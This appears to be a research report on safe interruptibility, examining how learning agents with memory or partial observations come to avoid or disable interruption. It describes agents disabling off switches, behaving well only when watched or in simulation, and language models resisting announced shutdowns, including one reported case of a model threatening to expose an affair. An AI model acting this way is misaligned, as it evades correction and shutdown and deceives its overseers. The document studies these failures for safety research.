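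Kozuno and colleagues list R2D2 among the algorithms that use uncorrected multi-step targets. If the checkpoint comes one step after the fork, a two-step target for the short route averages 0.1 after a lit doorway and 1 after a dark one. A recurrent network that remembers whether the doorway was lit can learn both values, and the robot then detours only when the guard is there. If the checkpoint is further away, the loss can still affect the values learned at the fork through the values of the states in between.

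With Peng's Q(λ), which mixes targets of different lengths, memory makes a robot start avoiding the short route at a lower λ. Without memory of the light, a robot values the short route at 1 − 0.45λ and avoids it once λ exceeds about 0.44. A robot that remembers a lit doorway starts avoiding the route at about 0.22, as at the original checkpoint.

### What the doorway light changes

The table shows what each kind of agent does once it has learned its values.

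| Learning target | Remembers the light? | Light on | Light off | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption-counting | no | long | long | 0.8 |
| Interruption-counting | yes | long | short | 0.9 |
| One-step Q-learning with an override | no | short | short | 0.55 |
| One-step Q-learning with an override | yes | short | short | 0.55 |

Without memory, an agent with an interruption-counting target is in the same position as the robot with no sign at the fork, and always takes the long route. With memory, it takes the long route only when the guard is on duty, and averages (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. Memory makes no difference to one-step Q-learning here.

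Memory thus turns general avoidance into avoidance that depends on supervision, but only if the target already counts interruptions. This makes the avoidance harder to detect. The robot takes the short route only when the guard is off duty, so if engineers tested it just during his shifts, they would conclude that it always takes the long route.

The light can help even if it is sometimes wrong. The robot should take the long route when the probability that the guard is on duty, given what it remembers, is above the threshold of about 22% (exactly 2/9) from the checkpoint example. Suppose the light is right with probability q, whether or not the guard is there. After a dark doorway, the probability that he is on duty is 1 − q, so the short route is worthwhile only when q is above 7/9, or about 78%. If q is between 1/2 and 7/9, the robot takes the long route every time. Above 7/9, its average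 reward is 0.45 + 0.45q, which gives 0.855 for a light that is right 90% of the time.

If supervision is rare, memory can make an agent avoid it when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the guard is on duty in only 10% of runs. A robot without memory always takes the short route, for an average reward of 0.91. A robot that remembers the light detours after seeing a lit doorway if q exceeds 0.72. With a perfect light, it never meets the guard, and its average reward rises to 0.98.

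### Using an interruption as the warning

The robot can also learn about the guard by being stopped. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used policy optimisation to train a recurrent policy across many randomly drawn tasks. The policy receives its past actions and rewards, and a flag marking the end of each episode. It keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task, and training maximises the total reward over all of them. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast learning.

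After training, the fast part works with the weights fixed. Duan and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown chances of reward. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, it collected 6.7 rewards on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for a discounted version of the problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collected fewer rewards than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7.

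Suppose there is no doorway light, such a robot makes n trips in one day, and the guard is on duty either all day or not at all. Always taking the long route gives 0.8n. The robot could instead try the short route once, see whether the guard is there, and use the better route from then on. This gives 0.9n − 0.35 on average, which is more than 0.8n when n is at least 4. A robot that expects that many trips therefore risks one interruption to find out whether it needs to avoid others. Freezing its weights after training would not prevent this, because the adaptation happens in its memory.

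Li and colleagues studied what happens inside policies of this kind by training them on mazes and video games, with several architectures and two very different training methods. After a few episodes of a task, the hidden state settled into a repeating loop and returned to it after small disturbances. Similar behaviours had similar loops. A robot that behaves differently when the guard is away might have a separate loop for those days, which engineers could look for. Li and colleagues did not study interruptions, so this is only a possibility.

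### Why hiding the button is not enough

Riedl and Harrison (2017) argue in *Enter the Matrix* that removing the button, or the light, from the agent's input fails because the agent may infer the button from other observations. The agent may also discover by trial and error that locking a door leads to longer runs and more reward, without representing the button.

A robot with memory can also combine weak signs that it sees at different times. Suppose the designer removes the doorway light, but the robot passes the guard's parking space and later his coat hook. Each sign is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, which is below the 78% needed for selective avoidance. But if both indicate that he is away, the probability that he is away is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and the robot takes the short route. This happens in 29% of runs. To prevent it, the designer would have to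 remove every informative combination of signs. Even then, an interruption-counting agent would keep its general avoidance.

Riedl and Harrison also showed that the form of the interruption matters. In their grid world, a simulated human sometimes pressed a button to move the agent by remote control away from the cell where it earned reward. A Q-learning agent interrupted this way during training learned to walk to the button and disable it, and earned 9,945 per run. An agent whose interruptions began only after training left the button alone and earned 5,655. The 2016 theorem does not rule out an agent learning to disable the button if the remote control worked like the barrier at the checkpoint, moving the agent without recording the moves as its own actions.

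Riedl and Harrison propose leaving the button visible and hiding the loss of reward. When the human presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation in which the task continues and the agent keeps earning reward. In the same grid world, the agent then had no reason to disable the button. When the simulation ends, though, the agent may suddenly observe a different location. Riedl and Harrison note that this jump doesn't matter to a Q-learner without a model of the world. But a recurrent policy could remember its previous location, so the jump could become a sign that it had been interrupted.

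### Advance notice

Sometimes the agent should respond to a warning. If it is shut down every night at 2 a.m., a case Orseau and Armstrong left open, or is told of a shutdown in advance, it should prepare for the shutdown without resisting it. The agent would use the same cue to prepare as to resist.

In this example, a robot is carrying a fragile load when it receives notice of a halt. Delivering the load is worth 1. The halt subtracts 0.2 for delay, and a further 0.5 if the robot is still holding the load. Setting the load down first subtracts 0.1, and driving out of range of the stop signal subtracts 0.15. The columns show each plan's value under three valuation methods.

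| Plan | One-step Q-learning with an override | Counting every loss | Assuming the halt will happen whatever the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Set the load down | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Drive out of range | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

One-step Q-learning doesn't include the effect of the halt in its value estimates, so the robot carries on and damages the load. An agent that counts every loss, including losses from being halted, drives out of range. Langlois and Everitt's algorithms split in the same way in the off-switch and whisky experiments.

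The third column shows the desired behaviour, which takes into account the damage a halt would do but doesn't reward the robot for making the halt less likely. This specifies the goal, but the goal is harder to learn from experience. If driving out of range prevents the halt, the robot never observes how much damage the halt would have done there, so the designer would need a model or a simulator to supply that value.

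It may also be unclear what counts as preparation. A robot that hurries to finish a delivery before a 2 a.m. shutdown makes a routine shutdown less disruptive, but if the operators scheduled the shutdown to prevent the delivery, hurrying defeats their purpose. Withholding the schedule would not reliably stop the robot from hurrying, because a recurrent policy can learn to predict shutdowns by counting the steps since the last one.

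## Have trained agents been seen to avoid interruption when they could see it coming?

Trained agents have avoided interruptions in several small simulated worlds, and language models have evaded announced shutdowns in tests. In the simulated worlds, the learning target largely predicted which agents avoided interruption. But those agents could see everything they needed when they had to act, so those experiments provide little evidence about memory.

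### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built their environments as grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses a point at every step and gets 50 points for reaching a goal, which ends the run. A run lasts no more than 100 steps. Each environment also has a performance function, a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well the agent does what its designers want.

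In the off-switch task, the agent's path to the goal leads through a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 0.5 probability of stopping the agent there until the run ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by first stepping on a button, but this makes its path longer.

Taking the detour to use the button raises the agent's average score by more than 60 points when the direct path to the goal is at most 20 steps. A run that reaches the goal in n steps scores 50 − n, and a run that gets stuck in the corridor scores −100, so an agent that never uses the button averages −25 − n/2. The detour lowers the score of a successful run by about 4 points but ensures that the agent reaches the goal.

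Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of neural-network agent for a million steps each. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which uses a one-step Q-learning target, ignored the interruptions. The 2016 results would suggest this difference, although the theorems don't cover neural networks. The researchers ran each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable, so the published curves describe only agents that learned the task reasonably well.

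Both agents saw the contents of every cell at each step, so the corridor and the button were always in view, but nothing showed whether the corridor would stop the agent on a particular run. Like the example of the robot with no sign at the fork, the task can show whether an agent avoids interruptions in general, but not whether it would avoid them only when it saw one coming.

The scoring in this task has the same limit. The performance function counts only the reward from runs without an interruption. Leike and colleagues warn in a footnote that this is an imperfect stand-in for safe interruptibility, and that it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

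Suppose a light at the start shows whether the corridor will stop the agent on this run, and the agent presses the button only when the light is on. It then evades every interruption. If the score leaves out all runs in which an interruption was due, this agent gets a perfect score, because it takes the direct path on every run that counts. If the score leaves out only the runs in which the agent actually got stuck, the detours lower its score by about 4 points in half the runs, or 2 on average. An agent that can't see the light and always presses the button loses about 4 points on every run. The agent that sees the light therefore scores higher on safety, even though both agents evade every interruption.

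According to the footnote, the measure could also introduce a bias if someone used it as a training objective. For example, an agent trained on it might benefit from getting itself interrupted whenever a run was going badly, because that run would no longer count.

### The absent supervisor

In another gridworld, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present, which is the case in half the runs. The short path to the goal crosses a cell where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the longer path every time, but A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the short path whenever the supervisor was absent.

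Rainbow ignored the off switch but responded to the supervisor because the 30-point penalty, like the barrier at the checkpoint, is part of the environment. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, but it does show that both networks readily learned to act on a visible sign of supervision when their training targets included the reward lost to supervision.

Hiding the sign would help more here than it did at the checkpoint. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, entering the cell would lose it 15 points on average. A reward-maximising agent would then take the longer path on every run, as the designers want, as long as that path added fewer than 15 steps. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar approach, random inspections modelled on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates always feel watched. They also suggest penalising the agent for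 any statistical dependence between its actions and the supervisor's presence, but they tested neither idea.

### Four experiments with small tables

Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy in environments with a handful of states, fully visible to the agent. They also tested REINFORCE in one of the environments.

The first environment, Simulation-Oversight, tests an override that depends on the agent's whole policy. The agent chooses to perform a task either in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other setting 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns one point more in either setting. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent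 to abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

The table shows each algorithm's final behaviour in all four environments. The average rewards for the oversight task are calculated from the policies and the 10% chance of ending up in the other setting.

| Algorithm | Oversight task | Average reward there | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Average reward in inverting bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
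| Q-learning | chooses reality, exploits in both settings | −2.6 | no | yes | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | chooses reality, exploits in both settings | −2.6 | no | yes | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | chooses simulation, exploits in both settings | 0.6 | yes | no | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | yes | no | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | −0.54 |

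In the oversight task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the highest-reward policy, which is to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn". They consider the low-scoring Q-learning agent arguably preferable, because its attempts show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

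This deception works only if the agent can distinguish the simulation from reality. If the two looked the same, a memoryless agent would have to behave the same way in both. Its best option would then be to choose reality and do the task properly, for an average of 1.8. So whether an agent gains from deceiving this supervisor depends on what it can observe. An agent with memory might infer the difference from earlier observations, but Langlois and Everitt didn't test one.

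Langlois and Everitt also ran a slightly modified version of the off-switch task. In the original, an agent in the corridor cell might be free to move on or stuck for the rest of the run, and its position was the same in both cases. They added a separate cell where the agent is sent when interrupted, so that the override no longer depended on the past. They didn't expect this to affect the results, but it matters for partial observability because it removed the only fact about the interruption that an agent might have had to remember.

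Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone in their final policies, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Some virtual Sarsa runs, however, alternated between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt think was probably an effect of the fixed learning rate. They had chosen a fixed rate because the shrinking rate that the convergence theorem requires made learning extremely slow, even with a table and a tiny grid.

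This version of the whisky task shrinks the grid to four cells by two and makes drunkenness more harmful. After the agent drinks, random actions replace 90% of its choices, and most of these actions lead away from the goal.

The last environment is a bandit problem with three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1. The override reverses the agent's preferences, so that the more probable its policy makes a lever, the less often the agent actually pulls it:

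P_A(a | π) = exp(−3π(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−3π(a′)).

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best lever, so the override mostly gave them the other two. The evolution strategy put 65% of its probability on the worst lever and only 2% on the best, and earned 0.55 per pull. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the two better levers and earned −0.54. Choosing levers at random would have earned 0.

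REINFORCE therefore neither ignored this override nor learned to bypass it. A2C did bypass the off switch, but it took its detour before the override, just as the robot made its choice at the fork beforehand.

### The cart-pole notebooks

In early 2017, Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* tested interruptions on a standard control problem in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In the interrupted version, the run stops with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moves more than 1 unit to the right of centre, and a signal in the observation marks the interruption. Möhn trained each algorithm from scratch 156 times with and without interruptions, for 200 runs of up to 500 steps each.

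Möhn first reported that interruptions made Sarsa(λ), a multi-step form of Sarsa, spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times as many. He has since marked the notebook as outdated and warns that these conclusions appear not to hold up. Stuart Armstrong had found a flaw in how Möhn counted steps, as Möhn explained on the forum LessWrong under the name rmoehn. An interrupted cart's run ended at the limit, but an uninterrupted cart could cross it, come back and add more steps to its count. The interrupted cart would therefore seem to prefer the left even if both carts behaved identically before the limit. The results also varied widely between repetitions. In two of the four further repetitions Möhn lists, the interrupted Sarsa agent spent a larger share of its time on the right than the uninterrupted one.

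For a second notebook, Möhn collected ten times as much data and stopped counting once the cart had crossed the limit. The table shows the cart's average position, where negative numbers mean left of centre.

| Algorithm | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 |

Both algorithms kept the cart slightly further left when interrupted, but the shifts were less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the cart's position. Möhn wrote that he "ended up with more questions than answers".

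Möhn's interruptions ended the run instead of replacing an action, so even a clear shift in Q-learning's behavior wouldn't have been evidence against the theorem. Möhn listed a test with a proper interruption policy and the 2016 schedules for θ and ε as a possible next step.

### Why these experiments do not isolate memory

None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of memory. Leike and colleagues used feed-forward networks, which carry nothing over from earlier steps, although Rainbow received two consecutive transitions as input. Langlois and Everitt gave their agents the full state, and Möhn's agents saw the position of the cart that triggered each interruption. An experiment that isolates memory would have to train the same agent with and without a recurrent state, on a task where the warning disappears before the agent has to choose. It would also need a version with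 random warnings, to check that the agent was responding to what the warning predicted.

Removing an override after training would provide different evidence. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but not afterwards, so the car's policy should not come to rely on the supervisor. If the training software credits the corrected outcome to the car's proposed action, steering off the road can seem harmless, and the mistake only becomes apparent once the supervisor is gone. Under partial observability, a car with memory might also learn to recognise when the supervisor is active and steer carelessly only then. A test would miss this if the supervisor were always present, or if the signs of supervision were removed along with the supervisor.

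Agents can also learn to defeat a filter while it is still in place. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2017 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which this happened to a filter that was itself a learned model. The experiment shows that training can work against an override, but not whether memory played any part.

### Language models that read about their own shutdown

A language model generates each output from its input text, which usually includes the full record of its session, so it can respond to a shutdown notice that appeared many steps earlier. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 tested how models respond to such notices.

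These studies don't test the 2016 theorem, because the developers hadn't trained the models under an interruption scheme. The models' weights also stayed fixed during the tests, so the models couldn't learn from being shut down. The shutdown was an announced event in the environment, not an override that replaced the model's action.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research studied thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

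Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think the shutdown had any purpose other than interrupting it. The effect of instructions surprised him more. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if this interfered with the current task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

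Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) reports a similar test, reconstructed by the company's interpretability team from Palisade's published transcripts. The team worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shutdown notice arrived with the third maths problem, before the model could submit any answers. To comply, the model had to use the fetching command again immediately.

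| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning in advance, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Explicit priority for shutdown, and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, plus notice that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs per condition, and both models complied every time. Even with no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For 500 runs the limit is about 0.6%. The team expected that resistance might reappear with more samples or in a modified environment.

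The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures because Palisade counted only successful resistance, while the Google DeepMind team counted any action other than an immediate call to the command as a failure. The failures include runs in which the model saved its results or tried to submit its answers early. Some of these actions are like the robot's setting down its fragile load before a halt. Other failures were misunderstandings, as when the model made no call because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, which is why the team added the explanation. In some runs the model did try to interfere with the shutdown itself.

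The team concluded that the model resisted because its instructions didn't specify whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress. The control condition supports this explanation, because the model always complied when the shutdown no longer interfered with the task. The threat of replacement made no difference, though it should have provoked any drive for self-preservation. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, because small changes in wording affected the results too much to measure one.

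Another difficulty is that the model may not have believed the shutdown was real. Its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge in a third of the failures without an instruction and in 89% of the failures after an advance warning. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the transcripts for this count, and people checked a sample. A model that thinks the notice is a puzzle may behave differently when a real operator wants to stop it.

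In the tests with maths problems, the notice stated exactly what would trigger the shutdown. In an experiment on Claude 4, which Thorstad also describes, the model had to infer more. It had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to the example of the robot that combines a parking space and a coat hook, since the model combined separate pieces of information to predict the shutdown and find a way to prevent it.

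### What the shutdown tests are evidence of

Thorstad asks whether such results support the claim that people would struggle to shut down an AI system whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons to doubt that the Palisade study does. Its task involved no significant harm. It was a single study of a single task. The resistance that survived clear instructions came largely from one model, Grok 4. The Google DeepMind team eliminated resistance in the models it tested by making the instructions clearer still. The point about Grok 4 is weaker when models get no special instructions, because o3 and GPT-5 then resisted about as often as Grok 4.

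A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The commenter thought the models had worked out that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing their task, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this conclusion. Because preventing shutdown is useful for almost any goal, the commenter expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A prompt that suppresses it in one case would not prevent other harmful actions that also help a model reach its goal.

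One of the investigators replied that explaining the results required only a narrow form of this reasoning, in which a model resists because a shutdown would stop its assigned task, and that the results were not evidence that training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. Palisade has since said that it never claimed a survival motive either, and that it also attributes much of the behaviour to a drive to complete the task.

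The investigator and the reader still disagreed about how reassuring this is. The investigator thought the worst long-term risks become much easier to manage if developers can reliably tell a model in plain language that shutdown takes priority over everything else. The reader thought it makes little difference whether the motive lasts beyond a single session, because a capable model could work out each time that a shutdown would interfere with its current goal.

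## Why can interruptions change what Q-learning learns from incomplete observations?

In the off-switch gridworlds, one-step Q-learning ignored interruptions, and its agents could see everything that mattered to their choices. When an agent sees less, interruptions can distort the values it learns, even though its learning target never counts an interruption as a loss. This happens because interruptions change how often the agent encounters each hidden situation, and Q-learning averages over the situations the agent can't tell apart.

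### Two places that look the same

The fork example and its variants are this report's own calculations. Each episode starts at a fork. The action "go" gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to place L or R with equal probability, while "detour" gives 0 and always leads to R. The agent can't tell L from R. In either place, it can "pass" for a reward of 0.4 or "grab" for a reward of 1 in L and 0 in R. The episode then ends, and rewards are not discounted. Interruptions happen only at the fork, where a button forces "detour" with probability θ.

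This is aliasing, in which one entry in the agent's table stands for two different hidden states, or for two histories with different prospects. Here L and R share one entry for "grab".

Without interruptions, an agent that always goes ends up in L half the time. "Grab" is then worth 0.5, and the best plan, to go and then grab, earns 0.6. With interruptions, the agent reaches L only if the override fails to fire and chance then favours L. Leaving aside rare exploratory moves, the table's value for "grab" becomes

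(1 − θ)/2.

Above θ = 0.2 this is less than 0.4, so the agent learns to pass. Once the interruptions stop, it earns 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 per episode when it could earn 0.6. The shortfall of 0.1 recurs every time the agent is at the fork, which is half of all steps, so neither the shortfall nor its running average goes to zero. Q-learning is therefore not safely interruptible here in either the strong or the weak sense.

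The agent could have stored the right policy, since going and then grabbing requires no memory. It fails because its data come from the wrong mixture of places. Further learning without interruptions would slowly correct the entry. If the entry is a plain average of past rewards and θ was 0.9, the agent would need about 3.5 times as many new grabs as it made under interruptions before "grab" looked better than "pass". Until then, it would grab only when it explored.

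### Where the table converges

A general theorem covers such cases. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, allow the next observation and reward to depend on anything in the past. The agent treats some finite label s as the state, such as its current observation, and runs ordinary Q-learning. Theorem 2.1, restated here for rewards instead of costs, says that the table converges with probability 1, from any starting values, to the solution of

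Q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̄(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman equation of an MDP, but that MDP depends partly on the agent's own behaviour. The reward r̄(s, a) is the long-run average over the occasions when the agent perceived s and executed a, and P̄(s′ | s, a) is the share of those occasions on which it perceived s′ next. The behaviour policy affects both if it affects which hidden situations the agent is in when it perceives s.

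The theorem requires that these averages settle down, that the agent tries every pair (s, a) infinitely often, and that the step size for each pair shrinks like one over the number of visits. A sufficient condition for the averages is a form of ergodicity. For every function f, with probability 1,

(1/N) Σₜ f(sₜ₊₁, sₜ, aₜ, rₜ) → the average of f under a fixed distribution,

where the sum runs over the first N steps and the distribution gives every pair (s, a) a positive probability.

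With these step sizes, each table entry is a running average of its past targets. The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the sampling error that would remain even if the later values in the targets were correct. It vanishes because the averages converge. The second comes from errors elsewhere in the table, and it shrinks by roughly the factor γ, as in an MDP.

The fork meets the ergodicity condition if θ and the exploration rate are constants strictly between 0 and 1. But safe interruptibility requires θ to tend to 1, so the share of episodes in which the agent executes "go" tends to 0, and the limiting distribution no longer gives that pair a positive probability. The theorem still applies because it requires only that each pair be visited infinitely often and that its averages settle. As θ tends to 1, the value of "grab" tends to 0. The slow schedules for θ that preserved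 exploration in the 2016 proof don't prevent this, because under every permitted schedule, almost all of the agent's visits are eventually to R.

For POMDPs, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already found this limit when the agent treats its observations as states and follows a fixed behaviour policy μ. In their result the average reward is

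r̄(o, a) = Σₓ P_μ(x | o, a) r(x, a),

where x is the hidden state and P_μ(x | o, a) is the long-run probability of x when the agent sees o and takes a. At the fork, the probability of L behind a "grab" is (1 − θ)/2, which is how θ enters the table. They concluded that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep Q-learning's independence from the behaviour policy. This is right for the memoryless policies they studied but too strong for agents with memory.

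In Kara and Yüksel's example, a hidden disturbance breaks a machine whatever the operator does. The disturbance continues into the next step with probability 0.6 and starts after a calm step with probability 0.1. Repairs always work in calm steps. A repair costs 1, a broken machine costs 1.5 per step, and the discount factor is 0.7. An agent that sees only whether the machine works, and explores by repairing at random half the time, learns to repair whenever the machine is broken. Kara and Yüksel put the discounted cost of this policy at about 1.66. If the agent also sees whether the machine worked one step earlier, it learns to repair only after two broken steps in a row, which lowers the cost to about 1.59.

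An override that forced or blocked repairs would change what this agent learns about them. By this report's calculation from the same model, repairs appear to succeed 73% of the time if the behaviour policy repairs a broken machine in 10% of steps, but only 42% of the time if it does so in 90% of steps, because a machine that is still broken despite frequent repairs is probably in a bad spell. Interruptions can distort the learned values in this way without changing the learned policy. The agent that sees only the current condition would learn to repair in both cases, since in this model a repair is worthwhile whenever its apparent success rate exceeds about 35%.

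### The step of the 2016 proof that fails

Much of Orseau and Armstrong's argument for Q-learning still holds at the fork. The agent still tries every action infinitely often, and its base policy still becomes greedy with respect to its table. But Lemma 13, under which the table converges to Q⋆, no longer holds, because "grab" has no fixed average reward r(s, a). Its average reward is 0.5 after "go" and 0 after "detour".

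The failure appears in condition 3 of Lemma 12, the result on noisy iterations behind Lemma 13. This condition requires the expected error of the next target, given the history so far, to be at most γ times the largest error in the table, plus a term that fades to zero. Suppose the table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions, including 0.5 for "grab". The largest error is then zero, so the expected error of the next target would have to fade to zero. The error is 0 after "go" but −0.5 after a forced detour, however long the agent has been learning. The average over both cases is −θ/2, which moves further from zero as θ rises.

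Condition 3 is sufficient for convergence to Q⋆ but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove that the table converges to something else. Kara and Yüksel's theorem settles the question by giving the table's limit. Orseau and Armstrong's remark that I influences only the policy, not the environment, remains true at the fork. But under aliasing, the policy influences which hidden states lie behind an observation, so the environment appears to the agent to change when the policy does.

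*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) writes this error as a separate term in the Q-learning update. The term is the difference between the expected target given the full history and that given only s and a. Under a fixed behaviour policy, it averages to zero in the long run, so the table converges. The limit can still be wrong, since a different behaviour policy would produce a different average.

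They also bound how wrong the limit can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the next observation given s and a never differ by more than δ from those given the full history. Every learned value is then within

δ/(1 − γ)²

of the optimal value for an agent that uses the full history. At γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require δ to be at most 0.001. At the fork, the probability that "grab" pays off differs from its average by θ/2 after "go" and by (1 − θ)/2 after "detour". One of these is always at least 0.25, so at γ = 0.9 the bound would be at least 25, when no value can exceed 10. Kara and Yüksel consider such worst-case requirements over all histories too restrictive for POMDPs.

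### What one remembered action repairs

Suppose the agent remembers its last action, so its table has separate entries for the places it reaches after "go" and after "detour". "Grab" is then worth 0.5 after "go" and 0 after "detour", whatever θ is. The agent learns to go and grab, and to pass if an interruption forces it to take the detour. The error disappears as long as the override still lets the agent execute "go" infinitely often.

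The agent has to remember the action it executed. If the software stores "go" when the override forced a detour, the two cases share an entry again and the value of "grab" returns to (1 − θ)/2. Remembering one action is enough here because that action determines the probability of L. In other environments, an agent may need a longer window of past observations or a belief state.

Changing the learning target would not fix the problem at the fork. Safe Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa also learn (1 − θ)/2 for "grab", because the episode ends there and so the target is just the reward received.

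### Why this bias is different from avoidance

In the original example, the bias does not make the agent avoid or seek interruption, because "go" stays 0.1 ahead of "detour" at every θ and every episode starts at the fork. But if the agent can choose whether to visit the fork, the bias can make it do either.

Suppose each episode begins with a choice between the fork and another job, where nobody interrupts the agent. In one variant the override works as before, and in the other "detour" carries a penalty of 0.6 and always leads to L. Without interruptions, the fork is worth 0.6 in both variants. The table shows what a memoryless Q-learner does at θ = 0.9.

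| Effect of the override | Learned value of the fork | Reward for the other job | Best choice without interruptions | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads to R at no cost | 0.5 | 0.55 | fork | other job |
| leads to L at a cost of 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.8 | other job | fork |

In the first row, the agent stays away from the button because its data make the place beyond the fork look worse than it is. In the second row, forced detours put the agent in L so often that "grab" seems to be worth 0.95. The agent assigns this value to "go" too and keeps returning to the place where people interrupt it.

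The same bias can lead a Q-learner to disable the button. Suppose there is no other job, but before the fork the agent can disable the button by losing 0.05 reward, and a light that stays in view for the rest of the episode shows whether the button works. The table then has separate entries for a working button and a disabled one. With the original override, the fork is worth 0.5 when the button works and 0.6 when it doesn't, so the agent gains a net 0.05 by disabling it. If the override leads to L instead, the fork seems to be worth 1.05 with a working button and 0.6 without one. The agent would then leave a working button alone, and would give up as much as 0.45 reward to repair a broken one.

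In a fully observed world, Q-learning would do neither. Here the light matters because it separates interrupted from uninterrupted data. If the agent could not see the light, both kinds of episode would update the same Q-values, and the agent would have no reason to give up reward to disable the button. Its value for "grab" would still be wrong.

Adding memory of the last action removes the Q-learner's reason to disable or repair the button, because the fork is then worth 0.6 whatever the light shows. This shows that the incentive came from incomplete observations. An ordinary Sarsa agent with the same memory would still disable the button in both variants, because its target includes the interruption itself. It would value the fork at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 with a working button and at 0.6 without one.

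### When the agent's policy keeps changing its own data

The limits above assume that the behaviour policy converges. But a learning agent chooses actions using its Q-table, and under aliasing the values it learns depend on how it acts. There may be no fixed point, meaning no Q-table that learning would leave unchanged when the agent acts on it.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan use a small example to show how much aliasing can reduce an agent's return, even without interruptions. Two hidden states give the same observation. In one state, action A gives reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while action B gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that sees the state can receive R at every step. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action can receive R only on the first step and receives −R on every later step. With R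 = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first agent can achieve a discounted return of 10, while the second can achieve at most −8.

The best memoryless policy in this example chooses at random, which gives an expected return of 0. An agent that alternates between A and B loses R at most once and then earns R at every later step, for a return of at least 8. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan point out that the loss from confusing just two states grows with R, so it can be arbitrarily large.

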